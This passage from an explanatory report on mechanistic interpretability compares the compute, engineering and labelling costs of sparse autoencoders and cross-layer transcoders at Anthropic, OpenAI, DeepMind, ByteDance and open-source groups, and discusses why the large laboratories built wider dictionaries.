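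Even with these savings, DeepMind trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. All five models have weakly causal crosscoders, which are the only multi-layer dictionaries for the 4B, 12B and 27B models. Each crosscoder covers four layers, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. It needs only 10 decoder matrices, while a full CLT for the 27B model would need 1,953. Such a crosscoder can show that a concept at the middle of the model was already present a quarter of the way through, but it gives little information about what the layers in between did.

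### Open-source training

Outside the large laboratories, researchers began with very small models. The five groups behind *The Circuits Research Landscape* trained CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. CLTs generally beat separate transcoders with the same number of parameters, though the separate ones were "not dramatically worse". Larger CLTs have followed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists the first two in this table, and the parameter counts follow from the matrix shapes:

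| Subject model | Latents, all layers | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | 10 billion | Not given | Not given |
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 | 14 billion | Not given | Not given |
| Llama 3.2 1B (*CLT-Forge*) | 1.0 million | 20 billion | 300 million | 8 H100s for 17 hours |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (Zhuo and colleagues) | 1.2 million | 94 billion | 3.2 billion | 128 GPUs in the speed test |

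The *CLT-Forge* run took 136 GPU-hours. At the 50% efficiency Anthropic assumed, the same arithmetic would have taken only about 21, so outsiders may find it hard to match Anthropic's estimates of accelerator hours.

Memory is the main constraint for small groups, and Adam's running averages take up most of it. *The Circuits Research Landscape* reports good results with two-byte weights if the running averages stay at four bytes and the weights are updated with *stochastic rounding*. This rounds each number up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so that updates too small to register individually still add up. With two-byte gradients as well, each parameter would take 12 bytes instead of 16. Dropping one of Adam's two averages would reduce that to 8. The groups had some success with this but were still evaluating it.

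A CLT also needs the input and output of every MLP for every token, which for Llama 3.2 1B takes more than 130 TB per billion tokens. EleutherAI's open library, clt-training, regenerates these activations during training, as Sparsify does. It handles each layer as the model reaches it, so it can't shuffle tokens between documents. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results. *The Circuits Research Landscape* reports that not shuffling barely affected final performance, though it made training less stable. Neither gives enough detail to explain the disagreement, but the second report suggests that large batches reduce the need to shuffle.

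ByteDance's CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base is the largest open CLT by parameter count. By Zhuo and colleagues' formulas, sparse decoding needs about 56 times less arithmetic at their settings, but the measured speed-up was only 2.9×. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also reports a practical gain of only about 2× from sparse kernels, limited by memory bandwidth. DeepMind's linear growth in arithmetic therefore doesn't guarantee linear growth in training time. At ByteDance's fastest measured speed, training on 3.2 billion tokens would take about 39 hours on 128 GPUs, or roughly 4,900 GPU-hours. The team says the compute required kept it from training anything larger.

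The same paper shows why one limit on active latents for the whole model works better than a separate limit for each layer. Its method, Cross-Layer TopK, keeps the 360 strongest latents across all 36 layers, while the simpler version keeps 10 in each layer. After training, most of the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, used 12 to 14 latents each, and the last layer used fewer than one on average. Compared with the per-layer limit, the shared limit reduced unexplained variance only from 27.6% to 27.1%, but it raised the share of influence from prompt to output that passes entirely through latents from 0.577 to 0.617. A JumpReLU version used more active latents but reconstructed less accurately, leaving 32.2% of the variance unexplained, and 41% of its latents were dead.

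Many groups still avoid the compute needed to train a CLT on every layer. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used a separate transcoder for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, each with 131,072 latents. These transcoders have about 34 billion parameters in total, while a CLT of the same width would have 300 billion. *Chessformer* (2026) trained a CLT on just two layers of a chess-playing model, partly for lack of compute.

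Designs that need less compute have had mixed results. In *incremental* CLTs, all latents that write to a layer share that layer's decoder, which reduces the computation to about that of separate transcoders. On GPT-2, they performed no better than separate transcoders of the same size, but they roughly matched full CLTs when each layer also had a direct linear path from input to output.

### Shortcuts through the model

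A CLT can also be misleading because its latents can write to any later layer. Suppose the subject model first computes Texas from Dallas, then Austin from Texas. A CLT could represent this with a Dallas latent that activates a Texas latent, which then promotes Austin. But it could also let an early latent write "Austin" directly to a late layer. This shortcut would give the same prediction with one fewer active latent, so the sparsity penalty favours it even though it omits the intermediate step.

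*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of single-step ones in a small artificial model whose true computation is known. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this replacement. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but there too, CLTs and separate transcoders for each layer sometimes gave sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

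ByteDance's results are consistent with this. The third layer of Qwen3-8B-Base is easy to reconstruct, yet Cross-Layer TopK gave it 13.8 active latents per token, nearly as many as the hardest layers. According to Zhuo and colleagues, this happens because an early latent can contribute to every later layer but counts only once towards the limit. Some of those latents may represent concepts that do persist, and others may be shortcuts. Researchers can't distinguish the two by reconstruction error, so they have to change a latent's value in the subject model and check whether the later steps respond as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues tested their own graphs this way, and the results mostly matched the predictions.

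## How are millions of features displayed and labelled?

A trained dictionary is a long list of unlabelled directions. To learn what a latent responds to, a researcher reads text that activates it, so engineers need a program that finds such text for every latent. The results usually go on a web page called a *feature dashboard*, which shows passages with the activating tokens highlighted, how often the latent is active, and which output tokens its direction makes the subject model more likely to produce.

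### Anthropic's display pipeline

Anthropic searches a dataset of 100 million tokens for examples, using activations it has already stored. A single job did everything at first, but the team quickly outgrew that. By June 2024 the pipeline worked roughly like this:

1. Each job takes one slice of the data and one group of latents. For every latent, it keeps the K tokens with the highest activation and ten times as many random tokens on which the latent is active. The random ones show what the latent does when it is only weakly active.
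2. The program merges the results by latent, which gives the strongest examples across the whole dataset and a random sample of the rest.
3. For each example, it calculates how active the latent is on the surrounding tokens, and writes the result in a format the website can display.

The computation is fairly small because only the encoder has to run. With 34 million latents and an assumed activation size of 4,096, an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 20 hours to encode 100 million tokens. Moving the data was the hard part, and it caused the third step to fail.

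In the first version of that step, Anthropic divided the work by latent. Each job had to load the activations around its latents' examples, which were scattered randomly across the dataset. If K is 10 and a job handles 1,000 latents, it needs 110,000 examples, or about one token in every 900. With 20 tokens of context each, the examples make up only 2.2% of the dataset, but almost every stretch of data contains some of them. The job must therefore either make 110,000 tiny reads or read the whole dataset and discard 98% of it.

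The team fixed this by adding a first pass that splits the work by data, much like the training-data shuffle. Each job in this pass reads one slice of the activations and copies what each group of latents needs into a separate file for that group. In the second pass, each job handles one group of latents and reads only that group's files, which in the example hold 2.2 million tokens' worth of activations instead of 100 million. Tokens that several groups need are copied several times, so for 12 million latents the copies would total 264 times the dataset, whereas under the old scheme 12,000 jobs might each have read all of it.

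Finding examples for a wider dictionary also takes more text. Anthropic's largest dictionary, with about 12 million working latents, had latents for concepts as rare as roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. A dataset of 100 million tokens would contain only about eight examples of each of these. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of the latents in Gemma Scope's 131,072-latent dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B never activated on 10 million tokens of web text. The share fell to 1% on text closer to the dictionaries' training data.

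### Automatic labels

A person spending one minute on each dashboard would need about 100 working years to review 12 million latents. *DECODE* (2026), which describes a tool for finding faults in automatic labels, calls manual inspection infeasible even for dictionaries of 16,384 to 262,144 latents. Laboratories therefore use language models to write the labels.

To label a latent, Paulo and colleagues, most of them at EleutherAI, show 40 passages of 32 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B. They mark the activating tokens and list their activation strengths after each passage. The model then writes a short description. For example, one latent is active in phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "quickly circle back", and its label describes words for directional movement that often indicate a return or reversal.

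The choice of passages affects the label. Labels based only on passages with the strongest activations were concise but missed much of what the latent did at lower strengths. Labels based on passages from the whole range of activations scored better on average, though some were too vague to be useful.

The older way to check a label is *simulation*, the correlation test that Cunningham and colleagues used. Paulo and colleagues introduced several cheaper tests, including:

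- *Detection*: the scoring model reads whole passages and decides from the label which ones activate the latent.
- *Fuzzing*: the passages have some tokens marked, and the scoring model decides whether the right ones are marked.

They compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so fuzzing and detection matched the ratings about as well as simulation or better, with less compute. A high score doesn't prove that a label is right. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critical study of Anthropic's methods, cites the view that automatic labels are only hypotheses about what a latent represents.

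### What labelling costs

In July 2024, EleutherAI measured about 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens per label. At roughly 1,000 tokens per label, 12 million latents require about 12 billion tokens. Running a 70-billion-parameter model on them takes about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1,200 H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. That would cost about €2,400 at the earlier rate of €2 per hour.

Published prices from 2024 give similar figures for labelling and much higher ones for scoring. The first two rows below come from EleutherAI and the rest from Paulo and colleagues, who assumed 100 test passages per latent:

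| Task | Per million latents | For 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Label, GPT-4o mini | $160 | $1,900 |
| Label, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3,400 | $41,000 |
| Detection, Llama 70B | $5,900 | $71,000 |
| Fuzzing, Llama 70B | $6,800 | $81,000 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once, Llama 70B | $36,000 | $430,000 |
| Simulation, token by token, Llama 70B | $187,000 | $2.2 million |

The faster form of simulation needs the scoring model's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt, but providers of the leading closed models didn't offer those probabilities. Simulating 12 million latents token by token with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost about $26 million.

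Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling at $200 per million latents, which looks too low. The 40 passages they use to label each latent contain 1,280 tokens, and at the rate implied by their scoring costs, those tokens alone would cost about $440 per million latents. Even so, writing the labels costs little compared with checking them.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) give newer figures in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. A single-attempt label cost them $0.0002, or $2,400 for 12 million, about the same as in 2024 with the same model, GPT-4o mini. They also built an agent that writes test prompts, runs them through the subject model and revises its label up to four times. This took 13 calls and about 17,000 tokens per latent and cost $0.0061, or $73,000 for 12 million. For the more expensive GPT-5.4, they estimate $0.124 per latent,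 or $1.5 million for 12 million. That may be too low, since their measured cost with GPT-4o mini was three times what the same estimation method gives.

It isn't clear that the extra money buys better labels. On the agent's own seven measures, a revised label beat the original for 79% of latents with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, but only 64% with GPT-4o mini. Each original was compared with up to four revisions, and if all five labels were equally good, a revised one would come first 80% of the time by chance. Generating several labels and keeping the best may still help, but these win rates don't show that revision improves a typical label.

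Judging latents can cost far more in other fields. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports about $420 for a dictionary of 2,048 latents on a protein model, or $0.20 each. At that rate, judging 12 million latents would cost about $2.5 million. Judging only the latents that recur in independently trained dictionaries would cut the $420 to $43, but in the paper's test of 141 latents, this method found only about half as many interpretable ones. It also requires training the dictionary more than once, which would not be worth it for one as large as Anthropic's.

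### Labels that are too broad

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI warned that common scoring methods fail to catch labels that are too broad. They cite a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "the word 'stop'" has good *recall*, since it covers every case in which the latent is active, but poor *precision*, since it also covers many cases in which the latent is inactive. It still gets a high simulation score. The problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose latents are more specific.

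Random text rarely exposes the error. Suppose "stop" occurs once in 10,000 tokens. A test with 100 inactive passages of 32 tokens has only about a one-in-four chance of including the word. For ten occurrences, the scoring model would have to process around 100,000 tokens per latent, or 1.2 trillion for 12 million latents. That is a hundred times as many as writing the labels takes. Gao and colleagues call precision "extremely expensive" to evaluate with GPT-4 as the simulator.

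They instead used an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), a 2023 method that describes a latent with patterns of tokens. The program takes a passage that activates the latent and cuts it to the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces each remaining token with a filler to see whether that token matters, and puts a wildcard where it doesn't. For the "stop" latent, this should yield patterns such as "don't stop" and "can't stop". The program builds the patterns from up to 16 random activations and uses another 16 to measure recall. Matching patterns against text needs no language model, so measuring precision also takes little compute.

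The quality of the patterns varied widely. For one latent they had a precision of 97% and a recall of 56%, and for another, a precision of 6% and a recall of 5%. On GPT-2 small, patterns for TopK latents had over 1.5 times the recall of those for ReLU latents, with slightly lower precision. Gao and colleagues also replaced the latents' real values with values predicted from the patterns, and found that this preserved more of GPT-2 small's performance than rules based on pairs of adjacent tokens did. But N2G can capture only very simple patterns, so it would very probably fail on a latent as abstract as Anthropic's one for programming errors.

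Later work tries to make ordinary labels more precise. EleutherAI suggested testing a label against text that activates latents with similar directions, which should contain more near misses than random text. Its first attempt didn't properly handle latents that are active together. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the labelling model ten documents that activate the latent and ten that don't. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free-text labels with a structured language, which gave shorter and more consistent labels with similar accuracy.

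A latent may have no precise label if the dictionary divides a concept arbitrarily. *DECODE* calls this *incoherent splitting* and gives the example of two latents that respond to different sets of mathematical terms, with no discernible distinction between the sets.

Other latents are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words associated with reputation, though its inputs have no simple description. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a labelling method that also uses the tokens a latent promotes and the tokens that follow its strongest activations. The older method, even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, labelled one latent "citation numbers". The next token was always 8, and the new method labelled the latent "say 8".

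### Neuronpedia

Lin runs Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts dashboards and labels for open models, so research groups don't each have to build a display pipeline. It began in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that an early version was a role-playing game in which players explained neurons. They submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024, Neuronpedia dropped the game to focus on tools for researchers.

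When Lin released the site's code in March 2025, its public data took up over 4 TB and covered more than 60 million latents and other units, with over 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations. Neuronpedia now lists over 5 TB. Users can read dashboards, search labels, test a latent on their own text, and alter latents to change a model's output. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* says they don't need their own GPU for this. Programs can also request the data directly, and by June 2025 the site was handling up to 100,000 such requests a day.

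In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) reported that users could browse over 64 million of Gemma Scope 2's latents, but that dashboards and labels for some models were still unfinished. This was in late January 2026, more than a month after DeepMind announced the suite. At GPT-4o mini's 2024 cost, labelling all 64 million once would come to only about $10,000, while scoring the labels by detection with Llama 70B would come to nearly $400,000.

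Labels also go out of date as language models improve. In November 2025, Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced new labels for many of the original Gemma Scope dictionaries, written with a prompt designed for reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Outsiders could also relabel these dictionaries because the dictionaries and the subject models are public. Neuronpedia lists only models with public weights. OpenAI published its own viewer for the GPT-4 dictionary, but outsiders can't run new text through GPT-4 to test a label.

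## Did laboratories with large-model engineers pull ahead, and why?

In autumn 2023, researchers outside the large laboratories were roughly level with Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues posted their results in September, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published theirs on 4 October. Both teams studied very small models. Anthropic's widest dictionary had 131,072 latents, but each activation had only 512 numbers, so training on 8 billion tokens took about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At the speed and price assumed earlier, that would take less than five hours on one H100 and cost about €9.

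By June 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published dictionaries with tens of millions of latents, and both had trained them on their own leading models. The table lists the largest published dictionaries whose widths are known, along with two from smaller efforts for comparison:

| Date | Group | Subject model | Latents | Training tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Small non-profit and academic groups | Pythia-70M | 1,024 in the main comparison | About 7 million in one experiment | Cunningham and colleagues |
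| October 2023 | Anthropic | One-layer transformer | 131,072 | 8 billion | Bricken and colleagues |
| May 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | Not published | Templeton and colleagues |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 16.8 million | 40 billion | Gao and colleagues |
| August 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 1.0 million | 16 billion | Lieberum and colleagues |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million, all layers | 16 billion | Ameisen and colleagues |
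| December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3, up to 27B | 1.0 million | Not published | Google DeepMind |
| 2026 | ByteDance | Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.2 million, all layers | 3.2 billion | Zhuo and colleagues |
| 2026 | Single-GPU project | Llama-3.1-8B | 131,072 | 500 million | *Your LLM, Your Style* |

The Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen3 entries are for cross-layer transcoders, so their latent counts cover the whole model. The other counts are for a single layer.

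Anthropic's widest dictionary grew 256-fold between October 2023 and May 2024. Outside the laboratories, much of the work still used models the size of those Cunningham and colleagues had studied. Anthropic's research notes for April 2024 describe a prominent study of feature circuits that used Pythia-70M, and Templeton and colleagues cite public dictionaries for GPT-2 small. The circuits study needed dictionaries for several sites in every layer, which is easier with a small model. Even so, no dictionary from outside the laboratories was nearly as wide as theirs.

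Laboratories with large-model engineers led in scale more than in ideas. Google DeepMind fine-tuned some of its Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries to preserve the subject model's predictions, a method it credits to Braun and colleagues, whose paper came from the non-profit Apollo Research, and to later refinements by Karvonen. The laboratories' lead in width also stopped growing. Anthropic's dictionary from May 2024 still appears to be the widest published for a single layer.

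Every dictionary in the table with a million latents or more came from a company that trains large language models. These companies have skilled engineers and plenty of computing power, and some have closed models that nobody else can study, so the table alone can't show which advantage mattered most. Cases where a group had only some of these advantages are more informative.

### Access to closed models

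Outsiders couldn't train a dictionary on Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4 because they couldn't record the models' activations. This is enough to explain why only the models' owners produced dictionaries for them.

Access to large models doesn't explain the difference in dictionary width. An outsider could have trained tens of millions of latents on a large open model such as Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024. If access had been the only obstacle, very wide dictionaries for open models would probably have appeared soon afterwards.

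Access to the model also affects how others can use the dictionaries after training. Lieberum and colleagues say they released Gemma Scope partly because dictionaries for proprietary models are harder for other researchers to build on. OpenAI published its training code, its dictionaries for GPT-2 small and a viewer for the GPT-4 dictionary. Anthropic withheld even the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Templeton and colleagues attribute to safety and competitive reasons.

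A model's owner can also use text that resembles the model's training data, as Anthropic and DeepMind did. The developers of Llama and most other open models publish the weights but not the training text, so outsiders have to use public collections. Nobody has measured how much this difference matters for a very wide dictionary. It might matter most for rare concepts, since a dictionary can only learn concepts that appear in its training text.

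Interpretability researchers inside a laboratory may influence how it builds its models. In April 2024, Anthropic announced a small working group, spanning its interpretability and pretraining teams, to look for model designs that are easier to interpret. An outside group can try such designs in a small model of its own, but not in a commercial one.

Access to models has become less of an obstacle since 2024, as open models have improved. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has trained dictionaries for Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. ByteDance trained its cross-layer transcoder on an open-weight model from Alibaba, a competitor.

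### Computing power

Training OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary with dense arithmetic would take about 15,000 times as much computation as training Anthropic's widest dictionary of 2023. On the earlier assumptions, this raises the price of a single run from €9 to about €140,000. Few academic groups could have afforded the larger run, though most could have afforded the smaller one, and a team usually needs several attempts to find good settings. Lieberum and colleagues also write that the high cost of training a full suite limits research outside industry.

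The large laboratories were short of compute as well. OpenAI had too little to keep training its GPT-4 dictionary until it stopped improving. At Anthropic, Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer. They estimated that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training Claude had. They concluded that this "won't be tenable" and that the field needs far more efficient algorithms.

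DeepMind trained over 2,000 dictionaries for Gemma Scope, its first suite, rather than a single very wide one. The suite took about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP in total, roughly two-thirds as much as a dense run of the GPT-4 dictionary. With the same compute, DeepMind could have trained a dictionary of about 94 million latents on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, using 16 billion training tokens. That dictionary would have been nearly three times as wide as Anthropic's. Lieberum and colleagues considered a comprehensive suite essential for tracing computations through a model, while most earlier work on modern models had covered a single layer.

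DeepMind had the engineers, the chips and its own closed model, Gemini, but it published no autoencoder wider than about a million latents. Its place in the table therefore reflects its choice of research goal as much as any lack of resources. DeepMind would rank first by number of layers covered or by usefulness to other researchers.

For ByteDance, at least, hardware was a tighter limit than model access or engineering skill. It studied an open model and had engineers who could write efficient multi-GPU software, but it lacked the compute to train anything larger.

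### How much did engineering skill matter?

The clearest statement in favour of skill as an explanation is Anthropic's June 2024 post on the engineering challenges of interpretability, in which the company predicted that engineering would be one of the major bottlenecks to progress in the field. Anthropic contrasted this with its interpretability team's early papers, including *Toy Models of Superposition*, which needed relatively little engineering. The team had 18 members at the time and wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers.

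The post is an advertisement to recruit engineers, so the company had an obvious reason to stress their importance. Its planned hires are stronger evidence of that importance, because the company was prepared to pay for them.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI write that their largest dictionaries wouldn't have been feasible without their improvements to the training software. They couldn't have trained these dictionaries at any budget without software to split them among GPUs, while the sparse kernels mainly saved time and memory.

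Engineering skill and compute are partly interchangeable, because a group whose training runs ten times slower needs ten times as many GPU-hours for the same dictionary. Good engineers therefore helped the laboratories most where compute was already scarce, and it is hard to separate how much of the lead came from engineering and how much from compute.

Better training methods could help as much as better software. OpenAI got more working latents than Anthropic from a dictionary half as wide, probably in part because of its remedies for dead latents. These remedies take only a few lines of code, but finding them took many experiments, and experiments go faster with good infrastructure.

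Emmanuel Ameisen, lead author on *Circuit Tracing*, makes a similar point in the Latent Space podcast episode *The Utility of Interpretability*. He had fine-tuned production models at Anthropic before joining the interpretability team. He thinks that having an idea is often easier than getting an experiment to run and interpreting it correctly, so the most productive researchers are those who can test their ideas quickly. He has seen colleagues carry this skill from one team to a completely different one. However, he applies the argument mainly to pretraining and fine-tuning, and to interpretability only "to a certain extent".

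### Specialists or good generalists?

Other evidence suggests that the laboratories needed capable engineers but not necessarily specialists in training large models. Anthropic describes its shuffling problem as neither novel nor cutting-edge, and solved it with help from a blog post. The team's members came from neuroscience, mathematics, biology, physics and data visualisation as well as software engineering. It hoped to hire generalist engineers who could build data pipelines, run machine-learning experiments and make better use of GPUs.

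Strad, a recent graduate who summarised the video discussion published with the post, reports the same preference for breadth over narrow expertise. According to this second-hand account, the researchers found the mathematics of SAEs fairly simple and the distributed infrastructure hard.

Some habits from language-model training were unhelpful because several of the usual ways of dividing work among chips work poorly for a wide SAE. An engineer had to understand why those methods suit language models to recognize the problem.

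Other methods did carry over, but most were already public. OpenAI and DeepMind both based their tensor sharding on Megatron-LM, a method for large language models that Nvidia researchers described in 2019. The scaling laws, gradient clipping and Adam optimiser also came from published work. Outside engineers could read about all of these, but they usually lacked the chance to practise on hundreds of linked chips and find out which parts break.

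The laboratories also had supporting staff and software that a small group would lack. Templeton and colleagues thank Anthropic's Systems team for supporting the cluster and infrastructure. They used an in-house program to automatically manage cluster jobs that depend on each other's output. A run that collects activations, shuffles them, trains a dictionary and builds dashboards involves many of these jobs, and without such a program someone has to start each stage by hand and restart it after a failure.

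Anthropic's team didn't know at first whether SAEs would work, so it wrote quick solutions and invested in better infrastructure only as the results improved. It could keep increasing its investment because the company already had the chips and engineers. A university group with equally promising results would usually have needed a new grant to do the same.

### Who built the two largest dictionaries?

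Both papers include statements of who did what. These show that a handful of people wrote most of the infrastructure.

Anthropic's "Scaling Monosemanticity" has 26 authors, and the first three appear repeatedly under infrastructure in its author contributions. Adly Templeton wrote the code that split the dictionary among several chips. Jonathan Marcus built the core of the program that manages cluster jobs and, with help from Tom Conerly, the scalable shuffle. Templeton and Conerly expanded the collection of activations and sped up data loading, and all three extended the dashboards to millions of latents.

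Conerly also pressed the team to train a standard set of baseline dictionaries regularly. These baselines gave every experiment a point of comparison and could reveal when a change had accidentally made training worse. Anthropic had good reason to want such checks, because a bug had distorted its earlier results on ghost gradients.

The work was even more concentrated at OpenAI, where Leo Gao wrote the training code and the basic infrastructure for the GPT-4 experiments, worked on the GPU kernels and parallelism, and ran most of the scaling experiments. Gao and colleagues credit other authors with the dashboards, activation collection and most of the evaluation.

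Earlier papers show some of the authors' backgrounds, which the statements don't cover. Three of OpenAI's nine authors, Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu and Ilya Sutskever, had co-written the GPT-2 paper in 2019. Radford and Wu had also worked on *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), as had Tom Henighan, who led Anthropic's dictionary-learning project. Both teams that later measured scaling laws for SAEs therefore included researchers who had helped establish them for language models.

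Large-model engineers influenced the results. Radford suggested the fixed floor in OpenAI's formula for reconstruction error, and Gao and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Henighan for the idea.

But these veterans mostly advised or managed. Radford advised on optimisation, scaling and evaluation, Wu managed the core researchers and ran experiments, and Sutskever led the wider team with Jan Leike. Gao, who wrote the crucial software, had been the first author of The Pile (2020), an 800-gigabyte text collection for training language models, released by EleutherAI, then a volunteer group. He first worked with large-scale language-model data in the open-source community, and OpenAI gave him the hardware to apply that experience to GPT-4.

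### Hiring from a small field

The laboratories also pulled ahead by hiring outsiders. In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. Its team held 17 of them, having hired 10 people in 2023. OpenAI's paper had nine authors, and Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope paper had ten. Some of these authors were managers or advisers, but the three companies probably employed more than half of the field.

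Hoagy Cunningham, lead author of the outsiders' September 2023 paper, had joined Anthropic by May 2024. His earlier work had focused on the residual stream, and Anthropic's on a feed-forward layer. According to the contribution statement in Templeton and colleagues, he tested whether the residual stream would work for Claude 3 Sonnet, with Templeton's help. He also ran the experiment relating a concept's frequency to its chance of having its own latent.

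Cunningham's move complicates any comparison between outsiders and laboratories. Part of the difference between them in 2024 came from outsiders who joined laboratories, taking knowledge that might otherwise have helped a university group or non-profit scale up.

Newcomers outside the laboratories had good reasons to work on smaller models. Ameisen tells Latent Space that interpretability is relatively easy to enter because much of it needs no large cluster. A researcher can study an open model on a few GPUs, or sometimes on a laptop, and has fewer concepts to learn than in an older field such as physics. This made the field grow, but mostly by adding people who worked on small models and small dictionaries.

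### When the tools already exist

Engineering seems to be the greatest obstacle when a team first builds its tools. For the single-layer dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind kept the first suite's shuffling method and division of work among chips. It also used a variant of Leo Gao's sparse kernels for the multi-layer dictionaries. The Gemma Scope 2 paper has six authors, compared with ten for the first suite's paper, although the new suite has several times as many parameters.

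Five of the six authors had worked on the original Gemma Scope. The sixth, lead author Callum McDougall, is listed on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet paper, where he contributed mainly to the analysis of latents. So the project could draw on code or experience from all three laboratories.

Google DeepMind had existing tools to build on, but describes the engineering as harder than for the first suite, because the new one covered more models and included dictionaries that span several layers. Existing software made it easier to repeat an old design at a larger scale, but new designs created further problems.

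Other groups have benefited from shared tools too. OpenAI released its code in June 2024, and later work has built on its kernels. Small teams can also use SAELens, a widely used open-source library for training and analysing SAEs, or *CLT-Forge* or EleutherAI's libraries. Neuronpedia can host their dashboards.

As a result, training an ordinary dictionary no longer requires a specialist team. *Llama Scope* (2024), from an academic group, includes 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 131,072 latents each. By 2026, the project in *Your LLM, Your Style* could train a dictionary of that width on a single GPU. Such a dictionary is as wide as Anthropic's largest from 2023, but its activations are eight times as long and come from a far more capable model.

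The largest open releases of 2026, such as Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* and ByteDance's cross-layer transcoder, still come from companies that train language models. ByteDance's transcoder has 1.2 million latents across 36 layers. Its average of about 33,000 per layer is a thousandth of the width of Anthropic's dictionary for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

### What would it take to match the 2024 dictionaries?

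Outsiders now have strong open models and a published recipe, so the price of repeating OpenAI's run on an open model is a useful test of what still holds them back. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers per activation. With 16.8 million latents and 40 billion training tokens, the earlier assumptions give:

| Item | H100 hours | Price at €2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Running Llama 3.3 70B once over the tokens | 3,900 | €8,000 |
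| Training the dictionary, skipping zeros | 7,700 | €15,000 |
| Training the dictionary, multiplying zeros too | 46,000 | €93,000 |

The full run would therefore cost around €23,000 with ideal sparse kernels and €100,000 without them, excluding failed attempts and salaries. The training memory would fill 55 H100s, and the encoder's outputs would need more. The team would therefore have to rent a cluster with fast connections and keep it running reliably. On 128 GPUs, the number ByteDance used in its speed tests, the €23,000 run would take about four days.

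These sums are beyond many university groups, but a funded start-up or a large company could easily afford them. Yet no outside group appears to have published a single-layer dictionary with tens of millions of latents in the two years since OpenAI released its code. Cost and the difficulty of running a large cluster probably still deter some groups, but lack of access or ignorance of the method can't explain the gap.

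Other groups may not want a very wide dictionary. DeepMind could have trained a much wider one in 2024 but preferred to cover more layers, and its interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority in 2025. A group with €100,000 could train hundreds of ordinary dictionaries, and would choose a single very wide one only if it expected the extra latents to be useful.

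## Did larger dictionaries repay their cost?

A larger dictionary could be worth the extra compute if it reconstructs activations more accurately, contains latents for more concepts, or helps with a practical task such as detecting misuse. The evidence is strongest for the first benefit and weakest for the last.

### How much of GPT-4 survives the reconstruction?

Wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better, at least down to the apparent error floor. To test how this affects the subject model's predictions, researchers replace its activations at one layer with the reconstructions, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the predictions become. Gao and colleagues found that, with a fixed number of active latents, both this loss in prediction quality and the reconstruction error fell in a clean power law as dictionaries widened.

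Earlier papers usually reported the damage as a share of the loss recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

Here L_normal is the subject model's ordinary prediction loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstructions, and L_zero is its loss when every activation at that layer is zero. Even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure, because zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed so far and makes its predictions terrible. OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 recovers 98.2%, which is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

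Gao and colleagues prefer to measure the damage from imperfect reconstructions by comparing the affected model with weaker language models. When the autoencoder's reconstructions replace GPT-4's activations, GPT-4's loss matches that of a model trained with about 10% of its compute.

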